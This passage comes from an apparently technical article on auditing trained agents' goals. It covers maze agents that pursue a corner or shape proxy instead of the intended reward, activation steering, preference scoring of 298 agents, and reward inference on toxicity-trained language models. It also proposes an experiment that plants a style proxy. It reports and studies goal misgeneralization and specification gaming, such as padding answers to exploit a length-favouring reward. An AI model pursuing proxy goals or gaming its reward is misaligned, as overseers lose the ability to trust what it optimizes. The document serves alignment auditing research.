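- The agent starts with keys in its inventory. A chest-seeker goes straight to a chest, even if a loose key is closer in the other direction.
- The maze has keys but no chests. A key-collector gathers the keys, but a chest-seeker has no reason to do anything in particular, so it might gather them out of habit. This makes the test weaker than the other two.

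The agent's behavior also suggests a candidate reward that these levels would miss, one for reaching anything that looks like a key. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests. A reward for each key collected cannot explain this, because the agent already had those keys. An auditor could test the candidate by moving or hiding the inventory display.

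### When the mouse goes to the cheese

Mini and colleagues studied the mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by combining neighboring regions. The agent was otherwise trained in the same way as the CoinRun agent, with cheese in place of the coin.

To find out when the mouse goes to the cheese, Mini and colleagues recorded one run in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting that it will. The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Using three distances as features raised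 the accuracy to 82.4%, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

| Distance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top right square | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues trust the signs of these effects more than their sizes, because the distances are correlated. They are confident that the number of steps matters, partly because lengthening the path while keeping both straight-line distances fixed made the mouse far less likely to pursue the cheese. They have weaker evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square matters. When they repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the coefficient for that distance was zero for three networks and had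 the opposite sign for one.

Two mazes in the forum post show how much the cheese's distance from the top-right corner matters. In one, the mouse takes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, the mouse doesn't go even two squares out of its way.

### One reward or several goals

Reward inference would do badly here if "cheese" and "corner" were the only candidates. If the observer pooled the runs, the posterior for "cheese" would probably be close to 1, because most runs reach the cheese. The other 29% would count as errors, even though the maze's layout partly predicts them.

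A reward that combines both goals is more promising. Let the cheese be worth c and the corner k, with m steps from the decision square to the cheese and n steps to the corner. If the mouse can have only one of them, it should choose the cheese when

cγᵐ > kγⁿ

This rule correctly predicts that a longer path makes the cheese less attractive, but with γ = 0.999, twenty extra steps reduce its value by only 2%. For that to change its choice, the mouse would need to discount the future much more steeply than it did in training, or value the two goals almost equally. With γ = 0.9, the same twenty steps would reduce the value by 88%. Even then, the rule cannot easily explain the mazes from the forum post. It could produce both choices only if the path to the corner were shorter in the maze where the mouse doesn't take the detour, but the cheese in that maze is farther from the corner.

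Letting c depend on where the cheese is would solve this problem. Cheese near the corner would be worth more than cheese elsewhere, and this would still be one fixed reward function because the state includes the cheese's position. It would account for the strongest of the three effects, and discounting could account for the effect of path length. But an analyst can always add more such terms, and a reward that can take any value in any maze can be made to fit any policy. A richer reward is useful only if it is simple enough to predict the mouse's choices in mazes the analyst did not use to fit it.

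Mini and colleagues conclude instead that the network has several goals, and that the context determines which one it pursues. The forum post interprets the results through *shard theory*, which models a trained agent as a collection of shards, or influences on its decisions that different situations activate. During training, moves toward the cheese led to reward when the cheese was in the top right, so cheese there should attract the mouse more strongly. The researchers also predicted beforehand that straight-line distance would matter even after accounting for path length. This prediction supports the theory, although the distance effect is the least certain of the three.

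Alternatively, the mouse may want only cheese but plan badly. Long or winding paths may be hard for the network to trace, so it may fall back on going to the top right, where the cheese used to be. Some of its apparent pursuit of the corner would then be a capability failure. Mini and colleagues regard the predictability of the mouse's choices as evidence for context-dependent goals, but a planner whose mistakes depend on the maze would be predictable too. The mouse's refusal to make a detour of only two squares is harder to explain as bad planning, unless the network also has trouble recognizing cheese far from the corner.

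An auditor could test the version with fixed values by starting the mouse at different squares in the same maze. Each step from the decision square toward the cheese makes the cheese closer and the corner farther away, so a mouse that prefers the cheese at the decision square should prefer it even more after moving toward it. If the mouse reliably turned back, no fixed values for the cheese and the corner could explain its behavior under ordinary discounting. Mini and colleagues already calculate the network's action probabilities at every free square, which is the data this test needs. *Exploring shard like behavior* (2024) uses a maze-solving network to investigate a related hypothesis, that cheese significantly affects decisions only within a certain area around it.

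### Changing the network to test a goal

Mini and colleagues also changed the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an image, without retraining it. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive near the cheese and negative elsewhere.

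They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. They also calculated two vectors. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the activations with and without cheese when the mouse is at the start. The "top-right vector" is the difference between the activations for a maze with a path to the extreme top right and those for the original maze.

| Change | Effect |
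|---|---|
| Copy the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | The most likely move at the decision square changes in 40% of cases |
| Copy them from a maze with the cheese in the same place | The most likely move changes in 11% of cases |
| Set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 | The mouse often goes to the corresponding part of the maze |
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse is much less likely to choose the cheese |
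| Add the cheese vector | Almost no effect |
| Add the top-right vector | The mouse is more likely to choose the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | The mouse is no less likely to choose the corner |

Control over the mouse was partial. Changing one of 32,768 activations worked best for targets near the usual route to the top right. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step along the direct path to the target was 0.647 when channel 55 was changed and 0.695 when all 11 channels were. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either change, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

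These changes can check an inferred reward because they alter one part of the network's computation while the maze stays the same. An auditor who infers from behavior that the mouse values cheese can predict that copying activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere will redirect the mouse, and that copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place will not. The difference between 40% and 11% supports this prediction, although the 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information. If the mouse valued only the corner, neither change should have much effect.

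The check would work even in training mazes where the cheese is always in the corner and both goals fit the mouse's behavior equally well. If the mouse still went to the corner after the auditor suppressed its response to the cheese, something other than the cheese must be guiding it. In a maze, the auditor could get similar evidence more easily by deleting the cheese from the image. Changing the network internally is more useful when the auditor cannot edit the environment so freely, or wants to know whether two goals depend on separate parts of the network. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate. A single reward with two terms could also describe this behavior, but it would not reveal the separation.

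However, the changes may affect the agent's beliefs rather than its goals. A commenter on the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits this interpretation. One reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is just shorthand for the computation that draws the mouse toward the cheese, so changing the target changes the motivation. An auditor who makes a cheese-seeker believe that the cheese is somewhere else learns that it uses the cheese's location, but not how much it values cheese compared with the corner.

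Another commenter suggested repeating the subtraction in different layers. In the input image, it would erase the cheese, and it should do the same in later layers until the network starts to plan its moves. The layer where the effect changes might therefore show where the network goes from perception to planning.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels correspond to a direction such as up or right. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top right 5 by 5 squares, but often lead to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. Some components push toward the cheese and others toward the corner, and the mouse follows the stronger total push. An auditor could compare the total pushes with an inferred reward across many mazes. If the reward assigns a high value to distant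 cheese but the network hardly pushes toward it, the reward is wrong about that part of the maze, even if it fits the recorded runs.

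## Choices between two objects: 298 maze agents

Langosco and colleagues tested their line-seeking agent with one pair of objects, a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose by color rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested each of 298 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects, and in their mazes shape usually affected the choice more than color did. They also converted the choices into a score for every object, which is a small example of reward inference on trained neural networks.

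### Objects, mazes and training stages

The mazes are 8 by 8 grids. Each cell is a wall with probability 0.2, and the software discards any maze in which walls cut off a free cell. The agent and the objects start in random free cells, so location cannot become a proxy as it did for the mouse. A goal is an object with one color and one shape, such as a red cross. Training used three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which allows 12 goals. The tests added green objects, circles and hollow diamonds, which makes 24 objects and 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs.

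Each agent is a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young trained the agents with PPO, the method also used for the CoinRun agent, with γ = 0.95. Some were trained on a single goal, and others on one goal and then a second. For 108 of the 298 agents, the goal was the only object in the training mazes. The other 190 also encountered a distractor, an object that was not the goal, in at least one stage of training.

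After training, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes per pair of objects, or 27,600 per agent and about 8.2 million in all.

### Turning choices into scores

The inference gives each object a score and assumes that

P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If two objects have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to reach either one first. If the scores differ by 1, it reaches the higher-scoring object first 73% of the time. These probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which researchers also use to infer rewards from choices between texts. Brown and Young express the scores as Elo ratings, as in chess. One unit on the scale used here is about 174 Elo points.

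Some episodes end before the agent reaches either object. Brown and Young treat this outcome as another option, "no goal", and fix its score at 0. If no score were fixed, adding the same constant to all of them would leave the predictions unchanged. Because "no goal" has a score of 0, a positive score for an object means that the agent is more likely to reach that object than to reach neither.

In an example with invented scores, a red cross has a score of 2, a red ring 0.5 and a black ring −1. When the maze contains the cross and the red ring, the weights are e² = 7.39 for reaching the cross first, e^0.5 = 1.65 for reaching the ring first and e⁰ = 1 for reaching neither. In 100 episodes, the expected counts are about 74, 16 and 10. When the maze contains the two rings, they are about 55 for red, 12 for black and 33 for neither.

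An observer who has only these counts can estimate how strongly the agent prefers one object to another. The cross leads the red ring by ln(74/16) = 1.53 in log-odds, and the red ring leads the black ring by ln(55/12) = 1.52, so the cross should lead the black ring by about 3.05. The agent has not yet faced a choice between the cross and the black ring, but the observer can predict that it should reach the cross first in about 95% of the episodes in which it reaches either.

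The procedure has the three parts of a reward inference. The data are the choices, the hypothesis class contains every way of giving each object one number, and the behavior model is the Boltzmann model, with β absorbed into the scores. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as Boltzmann choices from a set of options. In a comparison the options are two runs, while in a demonstration they are all the runs the demonstrator could have made. In the paper's gridworld illustration, a demonstration rules out more reward functions than a comparison does.

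Brown and Young keep only the first object the agent reached, which reduces each episode from a demonstration to something close to a comparison. An agent that walked past a nearby ring to get to a distant cross counts the same as one that started next to the cross. The scores also don't show whether the agent values arriving at an object or each step toward it. This doesn't matter for predicting which object the agent reaches first, but it does for predicting how the agent would behave in a maze where no object is within reach.

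The layout of the mazes also affects the scores. Suppose an agent values a cross at 1 and a ring at 0.7, and can have only one. With γ = 0.95, it should go to the ring whenever the ring is at least seven steps closer. This agent never makes a mistake, but over many random mazes its choices would look like those of a Boltzmann agent with a moderate preference for crosses.

An agent can also step on an object it is not looking for. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this in 5-by-5 mazes by making one of the two objects invisible. The agent still stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the other, so they count a rate of 80% as a full preference. If 80% were the ceiling for every pair, an agent that always sought the better object would choose the first object over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third 80% of the time in each case. Scores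 fitted to the first two pairs would predict 94% for the first object over the third. The rate of accidental contact may differ in Brown and Young's larger mazes.

### Predicting held-out pairs

Brown and Young checked the scores by splitting each agent's 276 pairs into four parts and predicting the choices in each part from scores fitted to the other three. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding those in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted share of choices was off by about 9 points on average. If an agent is equally likely to choose either object, sampling noise over 100 choices would by itself produce an average error of about 4 points.

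This accuracy shows that one ranking summarizes most of an agent's choices, which was not guaranteed because preferences can be circular. If an agent chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses, each 70% of the time, the best fit would give all three the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

High accuracy on the held-out pairs does not show that the scores would carry over to new objects or a different kind of maze, because each object in those pairs also appeared in about 17 of the pairs used for fitting. Nor is it evidence that an agent pursues the training reward rather than a proxy, since an agent that consistently pursued either would be equally predictable. A low score may mean that the agent has trouble seeing an object rather than that it doesn't value it. This could affect the scores of black objects, which are the same color as the maze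 walls.

### What the agents valued

For an agent trained only on a red cross, each candidate goal would produce a different pattern of scores. If the agent had learned exactly its training reward, the red cross would have a high score and the other 23 objects would share a low one. The four crosses would share the high score if it had learned the proxy "reach any cross", and the six red objects would share it if it had learned "reach anything red". In the 253 of 276 pairs without the red cross, both objects give zero training reward, so a preference between them shows how the agent's goal has generalized without affecting its training reward.

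In the actual scores, the preference for the goal extends to objects that share its features, to a degree that depends on the feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, which resembles the first proxy. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, which resembles the second. On average, shape influenced the scores more than color did. Brown and Young attribute this to the biases of convolutional networks, since earlier research found that these networks classify images more by shape than by color. That explanation is incomplete, because the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line was also a convolutional network.

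The colors may explain some of the difference. Yellow shares color channels with red and green, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel, so learning to detect one doesn't help an agent detect the others.

Agents with two training stages also kept some of what they had learned in the first. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young found the same pattern across two-stage agents without distractors. Features that belonged only to the first goal scored much higher than in matched agents that had never trained on them. The second stage had no blue diamonds, so the agent never lost reward by going to one, and nothing in that stage discouraged the old preference.

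When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent that trained on another red object before the red cross came to value red more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. In some cases the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed, because the agent already pursued one of the new goal's features.

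The scores do not match the last training reward, and an auditor would have no single proxy to replace it with. This is the "neither" outcome, but it is more useful than the corridor observer's 50–50 split between "seek" and "avoid" because the hypothesis class was broad enough to yield a graded set of values that predict new choices.

However, Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the seed, one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The difference between the red-cross and red-diamond agents could therefore be partly luck. Brown and Young argue that their many related training histories partly substitute for repeated seeds. This is a reasonable defense of averages over many agents, including the one for persistence, but not of a finding about a single agent.

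### A value per object or a value per feature

The scores require 24 numbers per agent. A smaller hypothesis class uses 10, one for each of the four colors and six shapes, and adds an object's color and shape values to get its total value. Brown and Young compared these classes by their loss, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between the predicted probabilities and observed rates of the three outcomes (one object, the other or neither). Lower is better.

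| Model | Numbers fitted | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Prediction from training history | 57 for all agents together | 0.1513 |
| A value per feature, fitted to each agent | 10 per agent, 2,980 in all | 0.1247 |
| A value per object, fitted to each agent | 24 per agent, 7,152 in all | 0.0921 |

The ten feature values achieve 88% of the improvement over equal probabilities that the 24 object values do. An auditor could therefore describe most of an agent's preferences by color and shape, which is easier to interpret than a list of 24 objects and also allows predictions for new combinations.

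The remaining gap of 0.0326 nats per episode is too large to come only from fitting more numbers. It adds up to about 900 nats over an agent's 27,600 episodes, while 14 unnecessary numbers would be expected to gain only about 7 nats. Some objects must therefore be worth more or less to an agent than the separate values of their color and shape would suggest.

Giving each object a single value does not fit the data perfectly either. With 100 episodes per pair, sampling noise alone would leave a loss of about 0.01, but the actual loss is about nine times as large. No other set of fixed object values would do better under the Boltzmann model, so some of the model's assumptions must be wrong. Episodes that end at neither object probably cause some of the error. An agent that gets stuck in one maze out of ten will miss both objects there, however much it values them. The model can account for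 this only by lowering the objects' scores, so a capability failure partly appears as a lack of interest.

### Latent policy gradients

The prediction from training history comes from a method that Brown and Young call *latent policy gradients*. It simulates how an agent's preferences develop during training, using ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

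Here φ marks the object's color and shape, and w is the list of ten numbers that the simulated training changes. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features.

In the simplest case, the simulated agent chooses between its goal and nothing, and picks the goal with probability P = σ(v). The method then adjusts w in small steps to increase

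J = P + τh(P)

where h(P) is the entropy of the choice. The entropy term keeps the value of the goal from growing forever, and J reaches its maximum at v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's value rises toward 1.43, at which point the simulated agent picks the goal over nothing 81% of the time. A second training stage starts with the w that the first one produced. If there is a distractor, the simulated agent can choose that as well.

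The 57 fitted numbers are the 55 entries of S on and above its diagonal, a common starting value for w, and τ. Brown and Young adjusted them until the simulated preferences matched the choices of all the agents as closely as possible.

If w starts at zero, training on a goal with features φ gives another object, with features φ′, the value

v′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The matrix SSᵀ therefore measures how similar two objects are for the network's learning. Its diagonal gives the strength of each feature: 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is weaker than cross but stronger than diamond, which fits the difference between the red-cross and red-diamond agents.

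The published matrix is enough to work out some cases by hand. This table assumes that w starts at zero and that each stage continues until the goal's value reaches 1.43.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

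After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the simulated agent still values a blue diamond at 0.75 + 0.55 = 1.30, almost as much as the red cross. An agent trained only on the red cross would value the blue diamond at −0.12. The old preference persists because the second stage changes w only in the direction that raises the value of the red cross, which has little effect on the weights for blue and diamond.

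The agent first trained on a red diamond already values the red cross at 0.60 when the second stage begins, because the cross is red. It has less to learn, so the value of crosses reaches only 0.36 instead of 0.97. Brown and Young compare this to blocking in animal conditioning, in which a cue that already predicts a reward prevents an animal from learning about a second cue.

When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the loss was 0.1532, almost the same as for the full fit. A version that used only the last training goal had a loss of 0.2073, which is further evidence that the last training reward does not determine an agent's values. The order of the goals mattered less, as a version that treated both stages as simultaneous had a loss of 0.1554. When fitted only to single-stage agents, the method predicted two-stage agents with a loss of 0.1851, about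 half the loss from assigning equal probabilities.

Predicting values from an agent's history is still less accurate than measuring them from its choices. Excluding episodes that ended at neither object, prediction identified the preferred object in 79% of pairs that were not near ties. Scores fitted to the agent's own choices identified it in about 90% of held-out pairs.

### Training history as a prior

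These predictions could also serve as a prior for reward inference, although this is an inference from Brown and Young's results that they did not test. An auditor could center the prior for each object's value on the prediction from the agent's training history and set its width based on the prediction errors for other agents. The auditor would then use Bayes' rule to update the prior with the agent's choices.

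Such a prior would matter most when test runs are scarce. If its standard deviation for the difference between two scores is 1, it has about as much weight as four choices between objects that the agent picks equally often. After 100 choices it would hardly affect the result. But in training mazes where all the candidate goals predict the same behavior, the posterior would match the forecast, as it matched the observer's prior in the corridor.

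The forecast could also help the auditor choose tests. For the agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the forecast gives the blue diamond a high value, which is a good reason to put one in a test maze. An auditor who looked only at the last training reward might not think to include one.

The prior would need to be wide enough to allow for outliers like the agent that preferred the white gem. It would also be hard to obtain for other kinds of agents. Brown and Young needed 298 agents to estimate S. All of them had the same network design and training algorithm, in one kind of maze and with at most two stages. The matrix reflects that network's biases, such as its strong response to crosses. To use the method on a different network, an auditor would have to train and test a new set of agents or assume that the same biases apply.

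## Language models trained on a known reward

Researchers have also run reward inference on language models. They can train a model on a reward they know exactly, then check whether the inference recovers that reward from the model's text. The reward usually comes from a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how abusive a text is. During training, the model continues a prompt, the classifier scores the continuation, and reinforcement learning makes less toxic continuations more likely.

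Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both by PPO on 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They then used maximum margin inference to find a reward under which the demonstrator outscores other policies by as much as possible. The standard version computes a new policy for each candidate reward, which takes too long for a language model, so they instead compared text from each trained model with text from the same model before reinforcement learning. Their reward function was a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and they adjusted it to score the trained model's text higher.

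### Accuracy against labels and against the reward

The best inferred rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 80.40% accuracy for the smaller model and 78.20% for the larger one. Error rates in the appendix of the October 2025 revision imply accuracies of about 75% and 85%. The test uses 500 held-out comments, half of them labeled toxic, so it measures agreement with the labels, not with the classifier that supplied the reward.

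Agreement with the classifier is lower. In the revised appendix, the larger model's inferred reward agrees with it on 72.0% of the test comments, while a reward that labels every comment non-toxic agrees on 64.2%. Much of the disagreement is about the threshold for calling a comment toxic. The appendix's error rates imply that the inferred reward marked about 303 comments as toxic and the classifier about 179, and that both marked 171 of the same comments. Comparing pairs of texts cannot determine this threshold, because it reveals only differences between rewards. The inferred reward may therefore rank texts more like the classifier than 72.0% suggests. However, in the 2024 version, the smaller model's rank correlations with the classifier were low and unstable.

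When Joselowitz and colleagues repeated the inference with the same settings, accuracy ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the smaller model and from about 30% to 70% for the larger one. They attribute this to unidentifiability. Poor optimization could produce the same spread, so their explanation also requires showing that the inaccurate rewards explain the models' text as well as the accurate ones do. Joselowitz and colleagues found their best rewards only after many runs and saw no pattern in which runs succeeded. Whatever the cause, an auditor who doesn't know the model's goal has no labels for choosing among the runs and could pick a reward that does worse than guessing.

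They also ran the inference on models whose toxicity had barely changed during training. The reward inferred from the smaller model classified every test comment as non-toxic, and the reward inferred from the larger model identified only 18.4% of the toxic comments. This failure is somewhat reassuring, because any preference for non-toxic text that the method found in these models would have been spurious.

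### Pairs of texts and a linear reward

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) replaced the single inferred reward with a Bayesian posterior. All five also co-wrote the revised version of the earlier study. They trained seven models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters by PPO against a toxicity classifier, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from the trained model and one from the original (baseline) model.

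Their reward is linear:

R(o) = θ · φ(o)

Here φ(o) is a fixed vector that represents the text o, computed by averaging the language model's internal states. The inference estimates only the weights θ, which have a Gaussian prior centered on zero. The behavior model is the same Bradley–Terry model that Brown and Young used for choices between objects. It assumes that the trained model's text o⁺ is "preferred" to the baseline's text o⁻ with probability σ(α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻))), where α is a fixed constant.

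Neither model actually chose between the two texts, but the formula has another justification. If training finds the best possible trade-off between the reward and the penalty for drifting, then

π_trained(o) ∝ π_baseline(o) · exp(R(o)/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Given one text from each model, the odds that o₁ is the trained model's are then exp((R(o₁) − R(o₂))/λ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with α = 1/λ. The reward that fits best is therefore λ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write a text than the baseline, up to a constant for each prompt. It reflects everything that training changed, including side effects that nobody rewarded.

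Bou and colleagues report these results for their two Llama models. They also trained models on a helpfulness reward from a separate reward model.

| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| F1 score on single texts | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
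| Cohen's d | 1.325 | 1.821 | – | – |

The F1 score combines the share of toxic texts that the reward flags with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. For toxicity, AUROC is the probability that a random non-toxic text gets a higher reward than a random toxic one. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average rewards, measured in standard deviations. The larger model does clearly better than the smaller one on single texts for toxicity, but the two hardly differ for helpfulness.

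The accuracy on pairs suggests that the inferred reward captures more than whether a text is toxic. On a set of high-risk prompts, the baseline models wrote toxic continuations only about 12% to 26% of the time. If the test pairs are similar, both texts are non-toxic in about three quarters of them. A reward that only separated toxic from non-toxic text would have to guess on those pairs, so it would get at most about 63% of all pairs right. The other correct answers could come from milder degrees of toxicity or from changes in style and topic, and accuracy alone cannot show which.

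Bou and colleagues also call the predicted probabilities for pairs well calibrated. They report a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.0528 for the 1B model on toxicity. But any wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so 24.8% wrong predictions would give a score of at least 0.062. The accuracy and the Brier score therefore cannot both come from the same probabilities.

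### What a shrinking posterior measures

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior narrows. The log-determinant fell in every round, and they take this as evidence that unidentifiability was decreasing.

Their method would produce this result with almost any data. They approximate the posterior by giving each weight its own Gaussian distribution, independent of the others. At the best fit, the variance vᵢ of weight i satisfies

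1/vᵢ(new) = 1/vᵢ(old) + α² Σ E[p(1 − p)] · dᵢ²

The sum runs over the pairs in the round, p is the predicted probability that the trained model's text is preferred, and dᵢ is the difference between the two texts on feature i. The added term is never negative, so the variance cannot grow except through numerical error. If someone swapped the texts in each pair at random, the posterior would still narrow, probably faster, because p would stay near ½, where p(1 − p) is largest. A narrow posterior therefore doesn't show that the hypothesis class contains the right reward, just as the corridor observer could be nearly certain of "seek the coin" when neither candidate was right.

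Their strongest evidence for updating in rounds is a comparison on the 1B model. A single round of inference gave a log-determinant of −196, while five rounds gave −897, with nearly the same accuracy on pairs (0.760 and 0.752). But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both versions used all the pairs, the difference must come from the approximation or the optimization (each of the five rounds had its own 3,000 optimization steps). If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, the difference could just reflect the amount of data.

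Appendix E.3 does not state which version they ran, but a rough calculation suggests they used the smaller data set. The 1B model represents each text with 2,048 numbers, so a log-determinant of −196 averages −0.096 per weight. With a prior variance of 1, the data in that round added about 0.10 to each weight's inverse variance. Five times as much data would add 0.50 and bring the log-determinant to about −833, close to the reported −897.

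The fall also looks larger than it is because the log-determinant adds up thousands of weights. A drop of 701 over 2,048 weights reduces the typical standard deviation by only about 16%. The number of weights also distorts the comparison between models. Bou and colleagues cite the 8B model's lower log-determinant, −1,285, as evidence that its reward is easier to identify. That model has 4,096 weights, so it averages −0.31 per weight, compared with −0.44 for the 1B model. If both started from the same prior, the 8B model's posterior is wider per weight.

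### Keyword tests and retraining

To look for shortcuts, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and found that the inferred reward for the continuations became more uncertain. The reward's variance distinguished texts with inserted keywords from those without them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity score. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's statistical distance from the training data.

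That correlation is largely built into the method. For a linear reward with independent weights, the variance is

Var[R(o)] = Σ vᵢ φᵢ(o)²

which is itself a kind of squared distance from the average training text. The test therefore detects unusual text, which is useful, because an auditor should not trust the inferred reward there. But text that fits a proxy would look familiar from training, so its variance would stay low.

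As a harder test, Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline model with the posterior mean as its reward. With the reward from the first round of inference, the model wrote fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the text stayed coherent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. Retraining can expose a reward that orders recorded texts correctly but fails once a model optimizes it, because optimization leads to texts that neither model had written.

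Joselowitz and colleagues had mixed results with the same test in their 2024 version. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's rate of toxic output was 12.38% before reinforcement learning, 4.13% after training on the classifier and 3.49% after training on the inferred reward. The larger model's rates were 23.65%, 23.49% and 24.71%. Training on the classifier had barely reduced the larger model's toxic output, so its behavior contained little information about its reward.

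However, successful retraining would not rule out a proxy. If avoiding some other feature also lowers toxicity on the training prompts, a model retrained on that proxy would pass the test. The prompts would have to separate toxicity from the other feature, as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

### Planting a proxy

Neither study planted a proxy, and both used models expected to have learned the training reward. Recovering that reward shows that the method can find a goal the model has learned. Testing whether the method can detect a substitute goal would require a model that might have learned a different one.

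Researchers could create such a model by making toxicity coincide with writing style. They would first fine-tune a small model on polite comments that are all formal and insulting comments that are all informal. They would then train it by reinforcement learning, using a toxicity classifier to reward non-toxic text. The model would rarely write friendly slang or formal insults during this training, so it could earn the reward either by avoiding toxicity or by writing formally.

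| Text | Reward for low toxicity | Reward for formal style | Common in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and polite | High | High | Yes |
| Informal and polite | High | Low | No |
| Formal and insulting | Low | High | No |
| Informal and insulting | Low | Low | Yes |

Next, the researchers would give the model prompts that are likely to produce the two missing kinds of text, such as a chat between friends or a hostile letter from a lawyer. Its continuations would show which goal it had learned. The researchers would infer one reward from the training prompts alone and another with the new prompts included, then compare how the two rewards score the four kinds of text.

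Two control models would make the results easier to interpret, one trained on data in which style and toxicity are unrelated, and the other trained on a reward for formality. If an inference method cannot tell these two apart on the new prompts, it cannot be trusted on the model being tested. The researchers would also need several random seeds, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents could learn different preferences from the same training.

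Bou and colleagues' method would probably give a misleading answer on the training prompts. Suppose one feature measures politeness and another formality, and the two responses in each pair always differ by the same amount on both. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, and a symmetric prior divides that sum equally, whichever goal the model learned. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the difference between the weights has a variance of 2, and no number of training pairs can reduce it. But the method's approximation treats the weights as independent. If the pairs add 99 to each weight's inverse variance, the approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01 and their difference a variance of 0.02. The auditor would see a narrow posterior centered on equal weights, even though the data don't determine how much each feature matters. A posterior that allows correlations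 between weights would show this uncertainty.

### Related work from 2026

A non-exhaustive search up to October 2026 found no study that ran this experiment. In the closest one, *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each of five known reward models. For each prompt, their inferred reward had to pick out the trained model's response from a set with four baseline responses. Its rank correlation with the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then split the inferred reward into features and looked for ones that explained bad behavior, such as padding answers.

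Beigi and colleagues train models on flawed rewards, such as one that favors long answers, so the resulting bad behavior is specification gaming and not goal misgeneralization. To identify the harmful features, they also need roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of the bad behavior, which an auditor looking for an unknown proxy would not have.

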